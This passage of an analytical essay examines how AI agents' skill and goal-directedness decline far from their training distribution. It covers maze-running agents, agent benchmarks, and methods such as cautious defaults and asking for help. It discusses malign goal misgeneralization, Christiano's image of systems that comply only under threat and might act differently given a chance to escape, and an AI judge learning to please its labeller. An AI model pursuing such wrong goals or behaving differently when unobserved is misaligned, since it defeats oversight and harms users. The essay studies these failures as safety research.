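| Distance from training | Actual success, both mice | Full-ability success, mouse A | Goal-directedness, mouse A | Full-ability success, mouse B | Goal-directedness, mouse B |
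|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% | 1 | 90% | 1 |
| Small | 70% | 90% | 0.75 | 70% | 1 |
| Medium | 50% | 90% | 0.50 | 50% | 1 |
| Large | 30% | 90% | 0.25 | 30% | 1 |

Mouse A is losing its purpose, and mouse B is losing its skills. To get evidence like mouse A's, an experimenter would have to estimate the agent's ability in the same unfamiliar mazes at each distance from the training distribution, because skills measured in familiar mazes might not carry over. The agent's behavior would also have to fit the rival goals no better than before.

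Ability is easier to measure in a language model, because an experimenter can ask it to do one part of a task. A maze-running network cannot take instructions, but an experimenter could start it one junction from the cheese, or use the definition of capability that Shah and colleagues proposed and check whether a little extra training in the unfamiliar mazes quickly restores its performance. Both methods are imperfect. The network may do well near the cheese because the goal affects its behavior more strongly there, and extra training may teach a new skill instead of uncovering an old one.

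No published experiment seems to have produced mouse A's result. Everitt and colleagues separated an agent's ability from its use of that ability, but did not vary how unfamiliar the task was. Arghal and colleagues varied difficulty, but left the partly hidden grids out of their main experiments. They suspect that neither GPT-OSS-20B nor GPT-5.1 had trained on anything like those grids, so the grids may have been the most unfamiliar in the study.

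*SkillHorizon* reports the result closest to mouse A's. Success collapsed as tasks got longer, even though one of the models showed far more ability when run with different software. But the paper measures success against task length, which may or may not track distance from the training data. The failures also don't look gradual within a run. The model that completed 11 of 81 pages was apparently doing the right work until it stopped.

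## Whether training and scale push the decline further out

An agent that stops after 11 of 81 pages might finish them all with more training. A mouse that gets lost in large mazes might find its way if it had trained in a few of them, just as a few randomly placed coins helped in CoinRun. Scale alone is a less reliable remedy because its effect on the consistency of a model's errors depends on how consistency is measured.

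Training can raise an agent's score on an unfamiliar test in two ways. It can make performance decline more slowly as inputs move away from the training distribution, or it can widen that distribution to include the test environments or similar ones, making the test less unfamiliar. If training improved an agent only in the second way, its performance would still decline as quickly as before outside the wider distribution.

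### Reaching distant goals after training on near ones

Myers, Ji and Eysenbach (2025), in *Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, asked when an agent trained only on nearby goals can also reach distant ones, an ability they call horizon generalization. Their policies take the agent's current state and the goal as input.

Suppose a mouse has learned to reach any cheese within 10 steps by the shortest route, and we put the cheese 20 steps away. Halfway along the shortest route is a square, W, which the mouse could easily reach if W were its goal. A policy is planning-invariant if it makes the same move in both cases:

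policy(move | position, distant goal) = policy(move | position, waypoint on the way to that goal)

A planning-invariant mouse makes the right first move towards cheese 20 steps away because it would make the same move towards waypoint W. The cheese is then 19 steps away and another waypoint is within range, so the next move is right too. The mouse can therefore reach any goal 20 steps away. Repeating the argument from 20 steps extends its range to 40, then 80. Seven doublings take the range from 10 steps to 1,280, although the mouse never trained on a journey longer than 10.

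The proof requires the mouse to make short trips perfectly from every starting point. If it has never trained in the eastern part of the maze, waypoints there won't lead it to make the right moves, so the proof no longer applies. Myers and colleagues leave completely unseen states to other work, so their result covers new pairings of familiar places but not unfamiliar settings such as a green maze with yellow tiles.

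The waypoints must also come from a sensible measure of distance. The proof uses a quasimetric, in which the direct distance is never longer than the route through a third place, but the distance there may differ from the distance back, as with a one-way door. Without planning invariance, a policy can be perfect on journeys of some length and fail on journeys one step longer. Planning invariance alone isn't enough. A mouse that moves at random is planning-invariant because it ignores its goal, but it fails even on short journeys.

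No real network satisfies these conditions exactly, so Myers and colleagues define η as the share of its success rate that an agent keeps each time the distance to the goal doubles. The table shows what two values of η imply. For comparison, the last column shows the success rate of the mouse that errs at 5% of junctions and can't recover, relative to its success rate in a maze with ten junctions.

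| Distance to the goal, as a multiple of the starting distance | η = 0.8 | η = 0.5 | 5% errors, no recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| 8 | 0.51 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| 16 | 0.41 | 0.06 | under 0.001 |

An agent with a constant η declines much more slowly over long distances than one whose mistakes accumulate, so it must be recovering from some of them. Myers and colleagues also add up the success rate over all distances and call the total the agent's reach. The reach is only 1.125 times the trained distance when η is 0.1, and it is infinite when η is 0.5 or higher. Even with an infinite reach, an agent with η at 0.5 fails about 94% of the time at 16 times the trained distance.

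Researchers trained several kinds of policy on short trajectories in a simple navigation task and tested them on longer journeys. The best, CMD-1, kept about 80% of its success each time the journey length doubled. Its network can only represent distances that obey the quasimetric rule. Policies that measured distance as a straight line between learned representations kept about 50%, and one that used a standard network with no built-in notion of distance did worse. The policies that kept more of their success also gained less from being given waypoints, as the theory predicts.

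In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot was trained on goals at most 10 meters away and tested on more distant ones. Some methods worked partly at the longer distances, but none worked perfectly. Further tests, in a large S-shaped maze for the same robot and with a simulated humanoid, compared success at 5 meters with success at 10, 15 with 30, and 25 with 50. CMD again kept more of its success at the longer distances than the standard design did.

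The robot never trained on goals beyond 10 meters, so these experiments measure distance from training, which most plots against the number of steps to the goal do not. They cover only one kind of novelty, but they clearly show that success falls gradually with distance and that the network's design affects how fast.

The waypoint test also helps to distinguish a lack of ability from a lack of goal-directedness. If a mouse gets lost on the way to distant cheese but does well when given one waypoint after another, it can make each part of the trip, so the distant goal is probably failing to guide it. The test is not conclusive, because a good waypoint also does some of the mouse's planning.

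### Planning on larger puzzles

Planning invariance gives an agent some of the benefits of planning without an explicit plan. A few networks do seem to form plans, even without a built-in planner. In the puzzle Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a walled grid. A box pushed into a corner can't be moved again, so a player who doesn't look ahead often makes the puzzle unsolvable.

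Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, studied a network that had learned the game by trial and error. They found a representation of its plan that predicts its moves about 50 steps ahead, and showed that the plan affects what the network does. The plan gets longer and better over the first few steps of a puzzle. The network sometimes walks in circles at the start to gain extra steps for computation, and training reinforces this. An observer who judged the network only by how efficient its moves were would score the circling as weak pursuit of the goal.

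The researchers used these findings to extend the trained network to puzzles much larger than those it had trained on. This is evidence that a learned planner can work outside its training range, but it doesn't show how planning degrades as puzzles get larger. That would require the share of puzzles solved at each size and a measure of how far ahead the plans still predict the moves.

The way the network plans suggests why a change in grid size might affect it less than other kinds of novelty. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) partially reverse-engineers such a network and describes its plan as a set of maps of the grid. A high value at a square on one map means that a box there will be pushed in a certain direction. The network extends these paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the goals, and puts negative values at obstacles.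 It does this with convolutions, small filters that apply the same calculation at every square. A larger grid therefore needs more rounds of the same calculation but no new skill.

The network's filters encode how each move changes a position, which is part of a model of how the game works, so they would not suit a puzzle with a different rule. If boxes slid two squares when pushed, the network would extend its paths just as efficiently, but the paths would be wrong.

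### Long goals and an accurate model of the world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens and colleagues, 2025) proves that the link between competence and such models extends beyond Sokoban. An agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals, including ones that take many steps, must have learned a model of how its environment responds to its actions. Someone who saw only the agent's choices could recover that model. The longer the goals an agent can handle, the more accurate its model must be. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to agents that see only part of their environment.

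A small error in an agent's beliefs can hurt it more on a longer task. Suppose a mouse succeeds 70% of the time when it tries to cross a slippery patch of floor. It will try ten times, and it gets cheese if it correctly predicts beforehand whether it will succeed more than six times. Predicting "more than six" wins 65% of the time. A mouse that believes its chance of crossing is 60% will predict "six or fewer" and win 35% of the time. Now suppose the mouse will try a thousand times and must predict whether it will succeed more than 650 times. A mouse with the correct belief wins more than 99.9% of the time, and the mistaken mouse almost never wins.

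An observer can also infer what chance of success the mouse is assuming by moving the line and watching where the mouse switches from one choice to the other. The estimate gets more precise with more crossings.

This suggests one reason agents might get worse at distant goals first. If a mouse's model of a strange maze is slightly wrong, it may still find nearby cheese while its plans for reaching distant cheese fail. That would be a loss of ability, since the mouse would still be pursuing the cheese. The theorem also doesn't establish how far a model stays accurate outside the environments where the agent is competent. In this account, more training can move the decline outward only if it makes the model accurate in more places.

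### Longer software tasks

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has the best-known measurements of how a decline has moved over time. It asks people to do software and research tasks and defines each task's length as the typical time taken by those who succeed. It then gives the same tasks to models and fits a curve of each model's success probability against task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its fitted probability of success is 50%, and its 80% horizon is the shorter length at which that probability is 80%.

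A review of METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, gives 50% horizons of two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) and nearly two hours for OpenAI's o3 (2025). The horizon doubled roughly every seven months over that period, or grew a little over threefold a year. A later LessWrong analysis, *METR Time Horizons*, put the growth at about tenfold a year and forecast that it would slow again once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets.

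Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* took the following horizons from METR's data in October 2026. The data don't cover the strongest current models because METR had last updated its page in May.

| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes |

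Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold. If METR's curve had only shifted outward, both would have grown by the same factor, so it also became flatter. The curve is a logistic function of the logarithm of task length, so the two horizons determine the rest of it.

| Task length | Predicted success, Opus 4.5 | Predicted success, Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
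| 15 minutes | 91% | 91% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 81% |
| 4 hours | 54% | 66% |
| 16 hours | 29% | 46% |

The newer model was no better on short tasks and much better on long ones. This pattern is consistent with a slower decline, but the evidence is thin. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon runs from 5.3 to 60.6 hours. The tasks behind the original measurements mostly took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR wrote in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that even its updated set has relatively few tasks that the newest models fail. The far end of the curve therefore depends on a handful of long tasks.

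Task length is also a poor stand-in for distance from training. Software is one of the easiest fields to train on because developers have plenty of data and can check results automatically. A sixteen-hour programming task could therefore be closer to a model's training than a five-minute task in a field it wasn't prepared for. The growing horizons are evidence against a fixed limit on how long an agent can usefully pursue a goal, but they provide little evidence about how agents perform in unfamiliar surroundings.

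### Unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 was built to test that. It is a set of turn-based puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, played on a 64×64 grid of colored cells. Each game has several levels, and players get no instructions and aren't told the goal. The developers tried to make the games unlike existing ones and left out language and cultural symbols. Twenty-five games are public, and 110 are private and deliberately unlike the public ones. At least two of the ten members of the public who tried each game completed it without having seen it before.

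The score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. For each completed level,

level score = (actions a typical human needed / actions the AI needed)²

with a cap slightly above 1. The typical human is the middle one when the people who finished the level are ranked by how many actions they took. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all games. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation's paper on the test, cites SPL as the inspiration, but squaring makes this score harsher. An agent that finishes every level with twice the human number of actions gets 25%, where the unsquared ratio would give 50%. Another agent that plays the first two of five levels as efficiently as a person, then gets no further, gets 20%. The two have similar scores and would look quite different on a degradation curve.

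In March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.50%. The table gives the best results since then. In the standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The provider adapter setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long conversations.

| Model | Date (2026) | Standard setup | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.50% | – |
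| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The launch scores come from the foundation's paper, most of the others from ARC Prize's *Results* page, and the 79% for Fable 5.2 from *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The best models scored almost nothing on the test in spring, but it was essentially solved by September.

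Some of the low scores reflected the test setup more than the models. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that GPT-5.6 Sol's score tripled when it could keep its reasoning between moves and condense long conversations. With these settings, it finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model had passed the first level in the official setup. At low reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored 17.5% in the standard setup and 98.0% with the provider adapter. The games were equally unfamiliar in both cases, so the missing points came from the model losing track of what it had worked out.

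GPT-6 Astra was efficient on the levels it finished. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the provider adapter, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve. Instead, it found a "more binary-like pattern", in which a model that understands how a game works generally plays about as efficiently as a person.

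This seems to fit the view that smooth averages hide sudden failures better than the view that goal-directedness fades gradually. If it faded gradually, we'd expect models to finish many levels slowly and aimlessly. But the test is poorly suited to detecting this, because it stops an agent that has used five times as many actions as a human. A model still making weak progress towards the solution at that point would be recorded as having failed.

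### Flatter curves or closer tests

The rise from under 1% to nearly 100% could mean that models now cope better with novelty, or that the games are less novel to them than they were in March. The foundation thinks its two earlier tests, ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, which use still grids, became less novel in a similar way. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. The training then covers the possible puzzles so densely that the model needs little or no ability to adapt. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* quotes reasoning in which Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct color for each number in a puzzle, although the prompt hadn't explained the code.

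Two models from this autumn, Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1. On ARC-AGI-2, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%, but on ARC-AGI-3 they scored 2.55% and 72.44%. Dense training on static grids would explain why the smaller model does well on the older tests and badly on the new one, although a difference in test setup could also account for part of the gap.

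Developers could also generate interactive games to train on. The foundation keeps most of its games private and tries to discount systems built for its test, but it can't inspect what a company trained on. There is some evidence of more general improvement. Opus 5 completed five public games that no model had beaten, and The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that the foundation credited stronger logical reasoning. GPT-6 Astra wrote itself compact notes on the rules of each game, in a shorthand it made up as it played. A model could have learned to do this from similar games, but the habit would be useful in dissimilar ones too.

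The two explanations predict different results on a new set of environments that nobody has prepared for. If training has only widened the range of familiar inputs, scores should start near zero again, as they did when the foundation moved from still grids to games. If performance now declines more slowly as inputs become less familiar, a model that scores well on ARC-AGI-3 should keep a good part of its performance on the new set. The cleanest test would use a frozen model and environments built after its training ended, ordered in advance by how little they resemble anything public. Without access to the training data, researchers would still have to guess at that ordering.

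Astra's notes also suggest that an agent's distance from its training can change as it plays. The maze-running mouse has a frozen policy, and a strange maze is usually about as unfamiliar to it on the last move as on the first. A model that works out the rules while it plays can start far from anything it knows and soon understand the game. For such an agent, the number of actions it needs before it plays well may be a better measure of novelty than any distance computed beforehand.

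## Whether small shifts predict behavior under large ones

However researchers measure novelty, their tests stop at some distance from the training distribution, and an agent in use may go further. Researchers can extend a curve fitted to the test results, but the prediction depends on which curve they choose. Suppose a mouse's goal-directedness, on a scale from 0 to 1, is about 1.0 in its training mazes, 0.9 at a distance of 1 and 0.8 at a distance of 2. A straight line, an exponential curve and a logistic curve all fit these figures to within 0.05, but they predict very different behavior further out.

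| Distance d | Straight line, 1 − 0.1d | Exponential, 0.9^d | Logistic, 1 / (1 + e^(0.81d − 3.01)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.35 | 0.01 |

Choosing between the curves takes many more episodes in mildly strange mazes than in stranger ones. If each figure is the share of episodes in which the mouse succeeded, an experimenter needs about 6,400 episodes at distance 2, 1,000 at distance 3 and 120 at distance 5 for the gap between the line and the exponential to be two standard errors wide. Even then, a mouse whose success rate collapses at distance 6 could follow any of the curves exactly up to that point.

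Real systems that respond similarly to a small shift can respond very differently to a large one. In the LIBERO-MOR tests of robot arms, mild motion blur reduced the success rates of π0.5 and TBD-VLA by about the same proportion, but under the strongest blur π0.5 almost always failed, while TBD-VLA did about as well as before.

### Whether an aimless agent is harmless

The disagreement between the curves would matter less for safety if an agent far from its training became too aimless to do organized harm. Paul Christiano calls a failure benign if a system performs badly because it meets a novel situation it doesn't know how to handle, and malign if the system stays competent but pursues an unintended goal. A malign failure consistently works against what people want. If goal-directedness fades, failures at large distances should mostly be benign, and may be merely erratic.

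Christiano also gives a reason to think that malign failures are limited. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights, can make a part of the network intelligent only if that part does something during training, so a malign failure must rely on parts that were already in use during training. But he doesn't claim that these parts stop working on unfamiliar inputs, and the CoinRun agent kept jumping over obstacles after the coin had moved. Christiano imagines aliens who evolve humans to be mathematicians and judge them only by their answers. The humans solve every problem, but perhaps only because they expect to die otherwise, and they might behave very differently once they saw a chance to escape.

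Suppose an agent's competence and its goal both degrade gradually, whereas the reassuring view assumes that competence fails first. At distance d from the training distribution, let the agent's competence be 0.9^d and the chance that it pursues a wrong goal be 1 − 0.8^d. The product is a rough index of the harm it could do by competently pursuing a wrong goal.

| Distance d | Competence | Chance of a wrong goal | Product |
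|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.89 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.12 |

The product peaks near d = 5. Close to the training distribution, the agent is capable but usually has the right goal. Very far from it, the agent usually has a wrong goal but can't do much to pursue it. Moderate shifts are the worst because the agent often has a wrong goal and is still fairly capable.

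These numbers are invented, and the product treats skill and aim as failing independently. What matters is how the two rates compare:

| Competence | Chance of a wrong goal | Worst distance | Product there |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9^d | 1 − 0.8^d | 5.1 | 0.40 |
| 0.99^d | 1 − 0.8^d | 14.1 | 0.83 |
| 0.6^d | 1 − 0.8^d | 1.6 | 0.13 |
| 0.9^d | 1 − 0.95^d | 7.7 | 0.14 |

If competence persists much further from training but the goal is no more reliable, the peak is twice as high and occurs at a larger shift. Training that only extends an agent's skills could therefore make its failures more dangerous. If competence collapses quickly, the reassuring view is roughly right.

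*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* proposes making an agent's goal more reliable by training it against an adversary that looks for levels where the agent's regret is largest. Regret is how far the agent falls short of the best possible return. If a mouse goes to the corner instead of the cheese, its regret is large in levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the adversary keeps giving it such levels until it learns to go to the cheese. This can only correct wrong goals that show up in levels the adversary can build.

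The distinction between benign and malign failures is also blurry. Christiano gives the example of a system that predicts what a person wants and then searches for the strategy that best satisfies the prediction. A slightly wrong prediction is a mistake of competence, but a powerful search will turn it into a strategy that works against the person.

Aimless action can also do damage. Christiano accepts that benign failures could threaten human survival when the stakes are high enough, just as human incompetence could. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) points out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that an agent can recover from any error. A self-driving car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards, and it can kill someone by driving erratically on an unfamiliar road even if it has no wrong goal.

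### What an observer can predict

Even an agent that remains fully goal-directed can be impossible to predict in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) considers an agent that always takes the action it believes is best. An observer has watched it in one environment, where its beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct. The paper examines which actions the observer can rule out in a different environment.

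One example is a medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. In its training data, 40% of patients have blood pressure in a certain range. In that group, A works for half and B works for everyone. Over all patients, A works for 40% and B for 60%. The AI is then used on patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure into that range.

The results are known for the 40% who would have been in the range anyway. Nobody has seen what either treatment does for the other 60% once the drug has changed their blood pressure. B could therefore work for anywhere from 40% to 100% of the new patients, and A for anywhere from 20% to 80%. Bellot and colleagues give two models of the world that both fit everything anyone has observed. In one, B works for 80% of the new patients and A for 20%, while in the other, A works for 80% and B for 40%. The AI might believe either,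 so the observer can't tell which treatment it will choose.

By the same reasoning, predictability depends on how common the new condition was in the old environment. The 40% row in the table below is the published example, and the other rows change only the share of patients already in the range.

| Share of observed patients already in the range | Possible success of A | Possible success of B | Can the observer rule out A? |
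|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 45–55% | 90–100% | Yes |
| 70% | 35–65% | 70–100% | Yes |
| 40% | 20–80% | 40–100% | No |
| 10% | 5–95% | 10–100% | No |

The ranges widen steadily as the new condition becomes less familiar. They start to overlap when the share falls to two thirds, and from then on the observer can't draw any conclusion with certainty.

Watching the agent in several environments narrows the ranges, and knowing something about which variables cause which can narrow them too. But if the AI in the example moves to older patients, 90% of whom are in the range for unknown reasons, the observer can't rule out either treatment from that figure alone. If the AI knows that something has changed but nobody can specify how, the observer can't rule out any action, however much data there is from the old environment.

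Bellot and colleagues also consider an AI that pursues a proxy for the goal its designers intended. If the proxy is known to agree closely with the intended goal in the old environment, the observer can still predict the AI's behavior within limits, though wider ones. Without any known relation between the two, the AI's past behavior gives no information about what it will do.

These are limits on what an observer can prove. Someone who had to bet on the medical AI might reasonably bet on B, which did better among patients in the range and just as well among the others. But that bet rests on an assumption about how the world works beyond the data, as does choosing the exponential over the logistic.

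Prediction is even harder when we don't know which goal the agent learned. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two goals favor the same behavior throughout training, a training method that accepts any capable agent may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. In the paper's example, an AI is trained to judge whether code is correct, using labels from an engineer. Even if every label is right, the AI may instead learn to predict what the engineer would say. The two goals lead to different answers only when the code contains faults too subtle for the engineer to notice. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

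### What robustness to large shifts requires

An agent can cope with small shifts without knowing much about how its environment works. Suppose that in every training maze the cheese lies under a lamp. One mouse has learned to go to the cheese but gets lost in 5% of mazes, while another has learned to go to the lamp and never gets lost. If an experimenter moves the lamp in 5% of the test mazes, both mice will succeed about 95% of the time. If she moves it in every maze, the first mouse will still succeed 95% of the time and the second almost never will.

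Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent that does nearly as well as possible under a wide enough range of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment. Such a model captures what would happen if someone changed one thing, as well as which things usually occur together. The lower the agent's regret (its shortfall from the best possible performance), the more accurate its model must be, and an agent with no regret must have the exact model. Conversely, a good causal model is enough to work out a good policy for each shift.

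For example, a doctor might move to a ward where all the patients have received a treatment that cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't experiment on the patients to find out more. Knowing which symptoms went with which diseases on the old ward isn't enough to judge who is at risk. The doctor also has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases cause the symptoms.

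The theorem assumes that the agent knows what has changed, that its goal is fixed, and that its decisions don't affect the environment, so it doesn't cover a mouse whose moves determine what it sees next. Richens and Everitt expect that they could remove the last assumption. *General agents contain world models*, which does cover sequences of actions, suggests that pursuing many goals in one environment may require less causal knowledge than coping with many changes to it.

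An agent without a causal model must therefore fail under some large shift, but the theorem doesn't identify that shift or how far it is from the training distribution. Doing well under small shifts doesn't show that the agent has a causal model either. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, extends results of this kind to agents that act partly at random, see only part of their environment and do well only on average. He notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must make distinctions its tests never check.

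His analysis of simple bets shows that some tests reveal much more about an agent than others. Suppose an agent must choose between two options that succeed 75% and 25% of the time. If its success rate is within 5% of the best possible rate, it can choose the worse option at most 7.5% of the time. If the options succeed 51% and 49% of the time, an agent that always chooses the worse one still comes within 4% of the best possible rate, so meeting the 5% threshold is no evidence that it can tell the options apart. Likewise, a mild shift can't show whether a mouse knows what cheese is if following the lamp barely reduces its success.

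### A cautious default

Developers who can't predict what an agent will do far from its training distribution can still try to choose its fallback behavior. As inputs become stranger, many networks drift towards the best answer they could give without using the input, and that answer depends on how developers set up the training. Kang and colleagues used this tendency in the task where a correct answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −4 and abstaining scores 0.

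One experiment compared two networks on four sets of images. The first predicted the reward for each choice and took the best, so its default was to abstain. The second was a standard classifier, which names the most likely class and is given no incentive to abstain. The two earned similar rewards on images like those in training. As the images became stranger, the reward predictor abstained increasingly often, while the classifier kept guessing and the gap between their rewards widened in the reward predictor's favor.

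Kang and colleagues also built an ideal version that could use the strange test images to adjust its confidence. The reward predictor came much closer to this ideal than to the classifier. They don't consider the reward predictor the best available method for the task, but it became cautious without training on any strange images.

The network's caution depends on the training data as well as the rewards. With ten equally common classes, abstaining is the best default. If one class made up 90% of the training images, always naming it would earn 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.5 on average, and the network would drift towards naming it for every unfamiliar image. With these rewards, the default is cautious only if no class makes up more than 80% of the data.

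Some unfamiliar inputs also push a network away from its default, as the images altered to mislead it did. A cautious default works only if some action is safe in every situation. An image classifier can always decline to answer, but a car that stops whenever it is unsure may stop somewhere dangerous, such as a tunnel.

### Asking for help before the mistake

An agent could instead ask an expert to take over when its surroundings become unfamiliar, but this helps only if it asks in time. In the CoinRun tests by Trinh and colleagues, the agent usually asked only after it had run past the coin. Asking at random moments worked better, probably because some requests came early enough for the expert to steer it to the coin.

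They also tried a detector that asks for help when an observation looks unusual. Using the raw screen, it did barely better than asking based on the agent's own uncertainty, perhaps because a coin takes up so few pixels. Using the agent's internal features, it did about as well as asking at random. It asked throughout the level, with no apparent connection to the coin.

The timing problem can be solved. The two helpers that Trinh and colleagues trained directly on the test levels did far better than every other method, and better than the expert playing alone. But training on the test levels isn't possible when the goal is to prepare for situations that haven't happened yet.

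Danesh and colleagues found similar results in a larger comparison. No method came first in more than three of the 19 environments, and asking for help at a fixed random rate was among the most successful. When they trained helpers on the test environments, those that could see the raw observations generally did better than those that had only the agent's internal signals. An agent trained only to do a task alone may have no usable internal signal that it can't handle a situation.

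Danesh and colleagues also had to decide how readily an agent should ask for help, without using the test environments. They imitated the test by training a weaker agent on a small number of tasks and letting the original agent play the expert. This worked well, but to make the weaker agent suitably weak, they had to measure how badly the original agent does in the test environments, which they say would otherwise be impossible to predict.

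Plaut and colleagues prove that asking for help can work in principle. Their agent starts with no knowledge, can make irreversible errors, and can ask a mentor what to do at any step. Without the mentor, it could not tell an untried action that leads to permanent success from one that leads to permanent failure. Over time, its average shortfall from the mentor's performance approaches zero, and so does the rate at which it asks for help.

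The proof assumes that what the agent learns in one state carries over less reliably to other states as they become less similar, and that the agent measures similarity in a way that matches this decline. The second assumption can fail in CoinRun. Moving the coin changes few pixels, so a detector that compares screens pixel by pixel would rate the new screen as familiar even though the right action has changed.

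The guarantee also takes a long time to become useful if states have many dimensions. Plaut and colleagues show that the total shortfall over T steps grows no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions. Cutting the bound on the average shortfall tenfold therefore takes 10,000 times as many steps with one dimension, and 10²² times as many with ten.

A low average risk per step can also allow many catastrophes over a long run. If the chance of catastrophe at each step is one in a thousand, the agent should expect about a thousand catastrophes over a million steps. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) therefore proves a stronger result, that the total chance of catastrophe over all the steps approaches zero.

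The mentor may be fallible too. Mou and Wynn (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most work on deferring to people assumes their reliability is fixed, although people get tired and have biases. Their system checks the expert's recent record before deciding whether to defer, and it adapted better than earlier methods to changes in the expert's reliability in image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. Without such a check, an agent that asks for help more often as its surroundings become stranger could be relying on an expert who is increasingly tired and may also find them strange.

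### Testing an extrapolation

An experimenter can directly test whether behavior under small shifts predicts behavior under large ones by fitting several curves to the results at distances 0, 1 and 2, writing down what each predicts at 5 and 10, and only then running the agent at those distances. The distant results should play no part in choosing the curve, because an experimenter who sees them first can always find one that fits.

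The check has to cover several kinds of shift, since an agent's goal-directedness may decline predictably as mazes grow but not as their colors change. It is also better to test at distances on both sides of the one where the agent will be used. If a mouse will probably work at around distance 7, results at 5 and 10 are a much safer guide than results at 0, 1 and 2, although they could still miss a narrow failure in between.

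Tests like these can find failures but can't show that none remain. Christiano imagines that finding the Nth way a system fails takes 2^N seconds. At that rate, testers would find about 16 failures in a day and 24 in a year, and others would turn up later in use. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) argues that developers of conversational systems can write down a probability distribution over future inputs without showing that the inputs will follow it, because those inputs depend on what users choose to do and how the system replies. Any claim about future performance therefore needs a reason to think that test conditions resemble those in use.

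Measuring behavior in several ways can reveal a decline that a single measure would miss. In the corridor example, an agent with 100 steps to reach its goal still succeeded almost every time after its MEG per step had fallen by nearly nine tenths. Extrapolating from its success rate would have missed the steep drop that followed. Experimenters should also score behavior against likely rival goals. If the score for "go to the cheese" falls while the score for "go to the corner" stays high, the trend is toward harmful pursuit of the wrong goal rather than aimless behavior.

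Plots of single episodes show how an agent fails when its average success rate falls. The mouse that gets lost and the mouse that follows the lamp both succeed 95% of the time under the mild shift, but the second fails only in mazes where someone has moved the lamp. An experimenter who sorted the episodes by the lamp's position would find this after a few dozen such mazes, and could predict what would happen if the lamp moved in all of them. For an agent that can ask for help, it is useful to plot its uncertainty at each move and mark when it makes the mistake. In CoinRun, this plot would show the uncertainty rising too late to prevent the mistake.
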